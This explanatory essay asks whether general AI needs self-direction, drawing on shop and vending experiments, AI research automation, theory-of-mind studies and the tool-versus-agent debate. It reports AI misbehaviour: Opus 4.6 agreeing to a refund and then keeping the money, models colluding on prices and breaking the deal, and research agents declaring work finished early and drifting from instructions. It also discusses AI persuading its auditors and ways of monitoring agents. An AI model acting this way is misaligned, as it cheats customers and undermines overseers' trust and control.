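The discounts look more like a failure of weighting, because Claudius could explain the right priority but did not keep to it. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some items away. An employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

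For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, improved the shop's tools and added an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

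Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as friends. If so, Claudius was instructed to make a profit but already had a competing priority from training, which was to please whoever was talking to it. The evidence is Anthropic's account of its own product, and many of the customers were employees trying to trick the shop. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions between the phases, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model. People still stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward deals.

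Andon Labs had previously built a simulated version of the business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a vending machine. Each task is very simple, but the paper reports that performance often deteriorated over long periods. A second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

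TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulation with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs had calculated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, so even Opus 4.6 was far from running the business well. It also agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Unlike Claudius, which had given its customers too much weight, Opus 4.6 was following an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which gave customers no weight.

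Later models have earned more. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed competing machines and could email one another. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, though this is not directly comparable with the earlier balances because rivals' prices affect what each machine can earn. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

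*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model could earn more because it forecast demand accurately or because it stopped paying refunds. Some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions, which could help separate good estimates from questionable priorities.

### Who sets research priorities

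Setting priorities in research is a harder test than running a shop, because a shopkeeper can check the balance each evening, while a researcher may work for months before learning whether a question was worth asking. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of this work their systems do, though each company is measuring its own products.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

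OpenAI sorted its agents' output with a taxonomy from Epoch AI that begins with deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This measure may understate their part in planning, since a one-sentence decision can end a project that took thousands of lines of code. The low share may also reflect what researchers chose to ask for. The supervision figures are more informative, showing that someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

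On 17 September, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates AI research and development from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

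These ratings are also self-reported. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries risks. AL5 requires both ability and permission, so a system that could choose excellent research problems would stay at AL4 for as long as Anthropic required a person to approve its projects. The absence of any AL5 work therefore shows that people are still in charge, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do.

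Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when choosing goals. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

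Anthropic also tested a smaller kind of priority-setting, choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions just before a researcher took an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these percentages don't show that models have better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful, but it concerns only the next step of an investigation that somebody else had started.

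Anthropic argues that weak judgement about goals may not slow AI progress much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That could be true even if general intelligence requires the ability to set priorities, because an organisation can move quickly when a few people choose the directions and machines do nearly everything else.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, offer evidence from outside the companies. For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents had to decide which hypotheses to pursue, what evidence would be convincing and when to start again, though they did not choose the research question. The papers' original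 authors then reviewed the results.

The agents completed all the engineering, and the authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other used small experiments to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no approach would work. It could have started again with a copy that knew nothing of the failures, but it never abandoned the project's direction.

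The agents also had trouble weighing criticism. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most damaging, such as hand-picked or artificial data. But the reviewers also raised many minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar importance. When the agents needed to run new experiments, they qualified their claims instead. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, yet one agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.

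Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake: it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little money for the remaining nearly 100 hours. Despite notes and reminders, the Opus agents also gradually stopped following explicit instructions over the six days, including rules about exploration that they had acknowledged at the start.

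The sample was small, with only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit something and could not simply report that a project had failed, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, the human and AI reviewers agreed on many specific faults, and most of them recurred with a different model and different software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

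## Reading what people want and feel

Two of the clinic's three problems are easy to detect. The thermometer reads 9 °C, and the booking software stops responding. The quarrel shows only as a change of tone in some messages, and a system that can't tell what the change means won't add the quarrel to its list.

Other people cause many of the problems in a place like this. A colleague who feels slighted may stop passing on messages about patients. People also suffer from problems, often without saying so, and they decide what counts as a problem. Two nurses who insult each other all day may be enemies or old friends, and whether there is a problem depends on how they take the insults. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, list cooperation, moral judgement and understanding non-literal language among the activities that draw on theory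 of mind. They think it reasonable to expect theory of mind in any agent that socialises at a human level. Burnell and colleagues also include social cognition in their ten faculties.

### Inferring, recognising and feeling

People use the word "empathy" for several abilities, and a system could have some of them without the others. A system infers a belief when it works out that a nurse thinks somebody else has already called the repair firm. It recognises an emotion when it notices that she is anxious. It would feel an emotion only if it were anxious itself. To meet the autonomy requirement, a system needs at most to infer beliefs and recognise emotions, because one that judged the nurse's state correctly and responded well would do everything the clinic needs.

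Even among people, feeling empathy doesn't guarantee a good response. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. Across 2,904 text conversations, they reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and personalised coaching from a language model helped them express it better. Kumar and colleagues also note that in blind comparisons judges often rate models' replies as more empathic than people's. These ratings measure how a reply reads, so they are not evidence that the model felt anything or understood the particular person.

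### Working back from an action to a motive

A planning program works from a goal to a plan. Inverse planning, as *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains, infers the goal from the plan. The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(motive | action) ∝ P(action | motive) × P(motive)

P(motive) is the prior, or how likely the motive seemed before the action. P(action | motive) is how likely someone with that motive would be to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system multiplies the two probabilities for each possible motive and then scales the products to add up to 1.

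Suppose one of the clinic's two colleagues sends the other a curt reply. From what the system knows of her, there is a 0.8 chance that she is merely busy and a 0.2 chance that she is offended. Busy people are curt fairly often and offended people nearly always:

| Motive | Prior | Chance of a curt reply | Product | Chance after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Offended | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

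The chance of offence has more than doubled, to about 0.43, but she is still more likely to be busy. A second curt reply would raise it to about 0.69 if the two replies were independent evidence, which two messages from the same busy half-hour probably aren't. The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the colleague almost never takes offence and the system starts at 0.05, one curt reply raises the figure only to about 0.14. A newcomer and a longtime colleague could therefore read the same message differently and both be reasoning well.

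The calculation can't find an explanation that isn't on the list, such as the colleague having a migraine or always writing like that. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes its own model of a person's mind, with the beliefs and goals that seem relevant, and adjusts the model as it goes. In earlier work, researchers often had to specify these in advance.

Inverse planning also needs a view of how people turn motives into actions. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) explains that the usual view is a principle of rationality, under which people do what best serves their aims. Without some such assumption, endless combinations of motive and behaviour would fit what an observer sees. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a softer version, in which people usually choose well but sometimes slip:

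P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q measures how well an action serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If one action scores a point higher than another, a person with a β of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it as the other, and a person with a β of 3 is about 20 times as likely. At a β of zero, the person acts at random, so nothing about the goal can be learned from their actions. This version allows for occasional mistakes, but not for errors that always go in the same direction.

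### From motives to values

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to what a person values in general. The method, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Ng and Russell, infers the reward from behaviour. At the clinic, it could supply the weights the manager never wrote down. If she regularly pays overtime to finish the day's vaccinations but lets phone calls go unanswered, she presumably cares more about the vaccinations.

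Behaviour rarely shows exactly what a person values, because different values can lead to the same choices. Sometimes more evidence can resolve the doubt. If the manager has never had to choose between calming a quarrel and clearing a queue, her past behaviour doesn't show which she would put first, and the system could learn a lot by watching her make that choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* shows that a learner that can choose which situations a person faces may need only a few of them to remove this kind of doubt.

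More evidence of how someone behaves doesn't settle whether that behaviour reflects what she wants. Suppose the manager has put off dealing with staff quarrels for years. She may sensibly ignore them because she cares little about them, or she may care a great deal but dread awkward conversations. In the first case she would want the system to leave the two colleagues alone, and in the second she would be grateful for help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that nobody can uniquely split a person's behaviour into what the person wants and how the person plans, even after watching them in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it fails to rule out some wrong explanations that would lead to very bad decisions.

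Many people would take £50 today over £60 next week, but would wait the extra week for £60 if both payments were a year away. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that when people treat delay this way, their behaviour alone generally isn't enough to work out what would be best for them.

People face the same gap and deal with it by assuming that others are broadly like themselves and usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and hold that they can't come from observation alone. A language model may pick up many of them from human writing. It can also ask the manager what she wants, though it then has to assume that her answer is sincere. Some doubt will remain. In the off-switch game, a model of human control over a machine, the machine's doubt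 about what people want gives it a reason to let them turn it off.

### What theory-of-mind tests measure

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about two sisters. Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Someone who expects Sally to look on the table when she returns understands that Sally has a false belief. Hu and colleagues recount a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), Street, Siy and colleagues tested language models on chains of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and beat adults on chains with six links.

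Other researchers found that small changes to the stories, such as changing what a container is made of, could make models fail. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. Hu and colleagues think the two camps are partly answering different questions. Those who credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models give the same answers as people, while critics want to know whether the models reach those answers in the same way. Hu and colleagues compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

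Correct answers about what people want and feel would be enough for the autonomy requirement if they stayed correct in unfamiliar situations. How a system reaches those answers matters because a shortcut that works on well-known stories may fail in a clinic.

A model may also answer correctly without the answer changing what it does next. *Position* (2024), which argues that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, distinguishes "literal" theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting one's own actions to them). *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both in household and scheduling tasks where the participants knew different things. When Qwen-27B was told what its partner believed, its success on the household tasks rose from 55% to 75%, so it still failed a quarter of them. The smaller Qwen-4B answered every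 question about the beliefs it had received, but completed only 20% of the corresponding tasks. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging what the best systems can do.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two players must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one player is a nurse and the other a carpenter, and the words are "syringe", "saw", "gloves" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "gloves". If only the nurse knows, and both are aware of this, both should choose "saw", because the carpenter has no reason to think of syringes. If neither knows, the neutral word "time" is the best choice.

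Rocca and colleagues ran 90 of these games with each of 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more, most of the other models made the expected choice in only about 20% to 30% of games, usually because the better-informed player failed to account for what its partner didn't know. Even Gemini did poorly when neither player knew anything, unless it was instructed to consider the other player's knowledge. Gemini may have had an advantage because it also wrote the scenarios. The mistake the other models made also causes quarrels between people, as when a nurse blames a colleague for ignoring a rota change that the colleague never saw.

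In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models take part in a story, where they had to give simulated characters particular beliefs, true or false, by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to outperform a group of 40 people. Its results varied more than theirs when the setting changed, such as from a hospital to a wedding reception. The comparison is loose because the people, unlike the models, dragged objects around a screen.

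All six models were better at giving characters true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive signal for alignment. The difference may have little to do with honesty, because planting a false belief is harder, since the player must control what a character doesn't see, and the human participants showed the same pattern. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) cautions that in cooperative tasks, an agent may coordinate well with a partner and accurately predict the partner's actions without attributing any beliefs to it.

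### Emotions on paper and in conversation

Language models do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. One question asks whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace. Another asks test-takers to choose one of five responses to a colleague who has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions, and when 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as hard as the originals.

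The models' answers clearly show a lot of knowledge about emotions and what to do about them. But each question gives the relevant facts in a few sentences and lists the possible answers, and experts or psychological theories determine which answer is right. In the clinic's channel, the system would first have to detect that two people's messages had changed. The comparison with humans is also fairly weak, since many participants in those earlier studies were undergraduates.

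Gains on written tests may not carry over to conversation. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested techniques that had raised the theory-of-mind scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, such as instructing a model to take the user's perspective. In the study, 100 people talked to the altered and unaltered models for three rounds about a personal difficulty, such as a crisis at work, and ranked the replies in each round without knowing which model had written them. They showed no significant preference. In simulated counselling, the best techniques raised GPT-4o's average score significantly, from 7.37 to 7.58, but people may not notice such a small difference.

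People can also feel close to a partner that isn't reading them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. When students believed the partner was human, they felt closer to an AI than to real people. The researchers had prepared every reply beforehand, so neither kind of partner could respond to what the students wrote. The AI's answers seem to have created more closeness because they disclosed more about its invented life.

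### Faces and the European ban

Reading emotion from faces is more controversial than reading it from text. Schlegel and colleagues state that automatic recognition from video, audio and text now matches human accuracy, even with natural material. But according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), one of the recitals explaining the reasons for the European Union's AI Act refers to the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability".

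Both could be right, depending on what counts as accuracy. Software that labels a face "angry" may agree with observers even though the person was concentrating. If someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 30% of angry moments and 10% of others, Bayes' rule implies that only about 14% of their scowls happen when they are angry. A system that reported anger at every scowl would usually be wrong. Like people, it would do better if it also knew what had just happened to the person.

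The Act doesn't leave employers to judge this for themselves. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) reports that since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than it sounds. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists several uses that fall outside it:

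- inferring emotions from written text without biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as facial movements or the voice
- detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, for instance in pilots
- tracking the emotions of customers who ring a call centre

If the clinic were in the EU, this ban would not stop its system from noticing that messages had become curt, though privacy law might. The ban could stop the clinic from using a camera to see which staff were angry, and doing this in a clinic would probably not make it a medical use.

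The case for the ban may hold even if the software improves. AI Laws' *Teaching without emotions* argues that even a perfectly accurate system would undermine people's dignity and let institutions watch them in ways they could hardly see or contest. On this view, a general system could be excellent at reading faces and still not be permitted to read those of the people around it.

### Who needs social understanding

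A system that only proves theorems needs little ability to read what people want and feel. Its problems are stated exactly, and nobody's feelings affect whether a proof is valid. Gong and colleagues found that none of their techniques significantly improved results in mathematics, coding or document editing. This is only weak evidence for the point, because the techniques had small effects everywhere.

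Even a system that never acts unasked must infer what people want when their instructions are vague. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people making requests often leave out what seems obvious to them. A manager who says "cancel this afternoon's appointments" assumes that somebody will tell the patients, and a system given this task must work that out to do it properly.

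An artificial general intelligence must also recognise when it can't work out what someone wants. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. When instructions were incomplete, the agent asked a question before answering in 85.6% of cases. Across both complete and incomplete instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of cases. The second figure matters because an agent could score 100% on the first by asking a question every time.

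Systems that don't direct themselves can therefore need social understanding too. A chatbot that waits for every request needs it, while a self-directed system that ran an unstaffed weather station, finding and ranking the faults in its own instruments, would need very little. Self-direction makes misreading people more harmful, because a system with a broad mandate often acts when nobody is there to correct it. Asking people can also do harm, as a message asking the clinic's two colleagues whether they have fallen out could make things worse.

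If an AGI has to match people across most cognitive tasks, it can be expected to work out what other people want and feel, since teaching, managing, negotiating and nursing all involve doing so. That makes emotional intelligence hard to separate from general intelligence, though *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* calls for AI agents to have emotional intelligence as well as "general intelligence", as if the two were separate.

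### Persuasion

A system that understands people can also manipulate them. If the clinic's system knew that the manager dreaded patient complaints, it could word every request for permission so that refusing seemed likely to cause one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, these participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight hours and competed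 for cash prizes.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The changes are measured relative to a chat about a neutral topic. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

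In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The study suggests that the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster, rather than from reading people unusually well. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims closely tracked how far people changed their minds. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories,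 the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. However, the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and understanding someone may matter more face to face or over a long acquaintance.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

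Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods during the conversations. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on its auditors. Their results suggest that such a system might not need to understand its auditors especially well if it could produce claims faster than they could check them.

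## Whether general ability can be built without self-direction

A system that can out-argue its auditors is dangerous mainly if it has a goal that their findings could thwart. Several researchers have therefore proposed systems that are very capable but pursue no goals of their own. A tool AI answers or advises when someone asks, while an agent AI acts in the world to achieve goals. If a tool could match people across most cognitive tasks, general intelligence would not require self-direction in practice. Critics question whether anyone can make a tool that capable, and whether anyone who did would leave it as a tool.

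### Designs that leave self-direction out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI tools over agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to reject it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can program a system to display the answer and leave out the instructions for acting on it.

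At the clinic, such a tool would put "move the vaccines" at the top of a list and wait for the manager. The manager can easily check that advice, but a plan with 300 steps would be much harder. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary may leave out a downside people would care about. Gwern adds that users check less as they come to trust a tool.

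In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes many systems with bounded tasks in place of one general system, an approach he calls comprehensive AI services. The collection is general because some services develop new ones. When someone needs a task done that no existing service can do, the development services design, train, test and deploy a system for it, then improve it from feedback. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler states the idea as "automated service development is general intelligence". A service can use broad knowledge of the world for a single task, such as translation. Agents can exist in this scheme, but only as one kind of product among others.

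Drexler treats selecting tasks, guided by human goals, as part of development. For the clinic, this includes noticing that it needs a refrigerator monitor. A person could do this, or the clinic could commission a service that only lists what needs attention, in order of priority, and then stops. That service would find and rank problems without any further aim. Drexler acknowledges that a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent, and calls for more study of how to avoid this.

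*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be trained to explain the world from observations, not to act in it or to imitate or please people. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would account for uncertainty, so the system wouldn't have to rely entirely on the most likely theory.

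Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to screen the actions of AI agents. Suppose an agent at the clinic proposes to reset the refrigerator by cutting the power to a circuit. The Scientist AI gives a probability of 0.9 to a theory on which the circuit supplies only the refrigerator, and the chance of harm is 1%. It gives 0.1 to a theory on which the circuit also supplies medical equipment, and the chance of harm is 60%:

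P(harm) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069

If the clinic blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, the agent is not allowed to cut the power. A system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed it. The 2025 paper describes a design, not a working system, and the hard part is generating good enough theories about something as large as the world. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

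In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Under this definition, an expert AI that never starts work on its own would not count as an AGI. Aguirre would restrict the combination of all three properties, and wants developers to build tools that avoid it and that people can control to a degree that matches the tools' power. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a research assistant could be brilliant and versatile but act only on request.

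Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation that companies use to train and run AI, rather than rely on developers' restraint. He also wants strict liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would make their developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. More limited systems would be exempt. The caps would restrict intelligence more directly than autonomy, which someone can add to a finished model with little computation. Someone could therefore turn a general and intelligent tool into the kind of system he wants to prevent just by adding autonomy.

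### Whether acting pays better than advising

Gwern argues that markets will favour agents because people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor wants profits more than tips. People also slow a system down, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows by how much:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the total time taken by the step that engineers improve, and s is how many times faster they make it. Gwern considers a trading system in which a person's check takes half the time of each decision. If engineers make the software 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 1.98 times faster. No improvement to the software can more than double the overall speed, so the gain from removing the person grows as the software gets faster.

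Human involvement may also eventually stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games, and people have since come to contribute mostly by preparing openings.

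This argument is strong for stock trading, where a fraction of a second can be worth a lot of money. It is weaker at the clinic, where vaccines that will last three and a half hours can wait two minutes for the manager's approval. Chess also has a clear winner, and a bad move harms nobody outside the game. An owner has more reason to keep a person involved where mistakes can do serious harm and success is hard to define. Drexler argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside its central loop. A research director can review a project's direction every week even if the software runs an experiment every second.

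Karnofsky gives a different reply to the claim that developers will build agents in a race for power. He says this would be a reason for security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, and would not show that a general tool is impossible. He is right about the second point, but the security measures would have to work on every capable developer.

The commercial argument also supports only limited self-direction, because buyers have reason to pay for systems that carry out assigned tasks and broad mandates, but not for systems with their own ends. The clinic saves time if its system can call a repair firm without asking, and perhaps more if the system can decide which fault to report first. The clinic gains nothing if the system chooses a final purpose other than running the clinic.

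### Choosing what to compute

Gwern also makes the more ambitious claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning and reasoning involve many choices. Many neural networks already choose which parts of an input to concentrate on. Some choose how long to work on a question, or which examples to learn from next.

Such choices can save a lot of work. Suppose a researcher wants to find the temperature at which a vaccine begins to spoil, in a range divided into 1,024 steps, and each test gives a clear answer. She needs about a thousand tests if she fixes them all in advance, but only ten if she repeatedly tests the middle of the range and keeps the half that contains the threshold. For a permitted error of ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε under the fixed plan, but only to log(1/ε) when she chooses each test based on earlier results.

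A fixed dataset may contain almost nothing useful for some tasks. Gwern points out that random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system that studied only those movements could not learn to hold anything. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in those games.

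Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, and then it does what a tool does. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. Even if that assumption holds, the proof only compares agents with tools. An AGI has to match people across most cognitive tasks, which a tool could do while remaining inferior to the best possible agent.

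The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Karnofsky quotes, claims that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He says it has to plan what to learn and pick out good answers from a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky finds this vague, and points to ordinary software that does powerful searches and only reports the results. Each is partly right, as the researcher's search for the spoiling temperature helps to show. She makes ten real choices about what to test, but all of them serve a question that somebody could have assigned to her. If choosing steps counts as agency, every capable system needs some agency, but it doesn't follow that the system needs to choose its own questions.

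Tests in the outside world are harder to fit into a tool. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed, but it can recommend collecting more and explain why, and people can approve some simple collection methods in advance. For the vaccine, the researcher could approve the whole halving procedure at once and lose almost no time. But in open-ended research, nobody can list the useful experiments beforehand because each result changes which one is worth doing next, so a tool that needed permission for every experiment would be much slower. Acting can also be necessary for learning. In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, a system has to try moves to discover the rules. But the games' designers fixed the available moves, so a system can explore within narrow limits.

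Early language models are the best evidence that general ability can be built without self-direction. GPT-3 acquired a wide range of abilities by learning to predict text that people had already written, without choosing its data or acting on anything. But Gwern notes that GPT-3 could also imitate agents well. Much human writing records people pursuing goals, so a system that predicts it can learn to produce plans and play characters with goals. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training systems to imitate people. Developers have since trained models by trial and error on long tasks, so the abilities of the leading models of 2026 no longer show how far prediction alone can go.

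### A tool in a loop

A short program can turn a tool into an agent. It prompts the model for the next action, carries out that action, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Several readers made this point in response to Karnofsky's argument. The separation of steps that he relied on makes the conversion easy, because anyone who can replace "execute" with "display" can also change it back.

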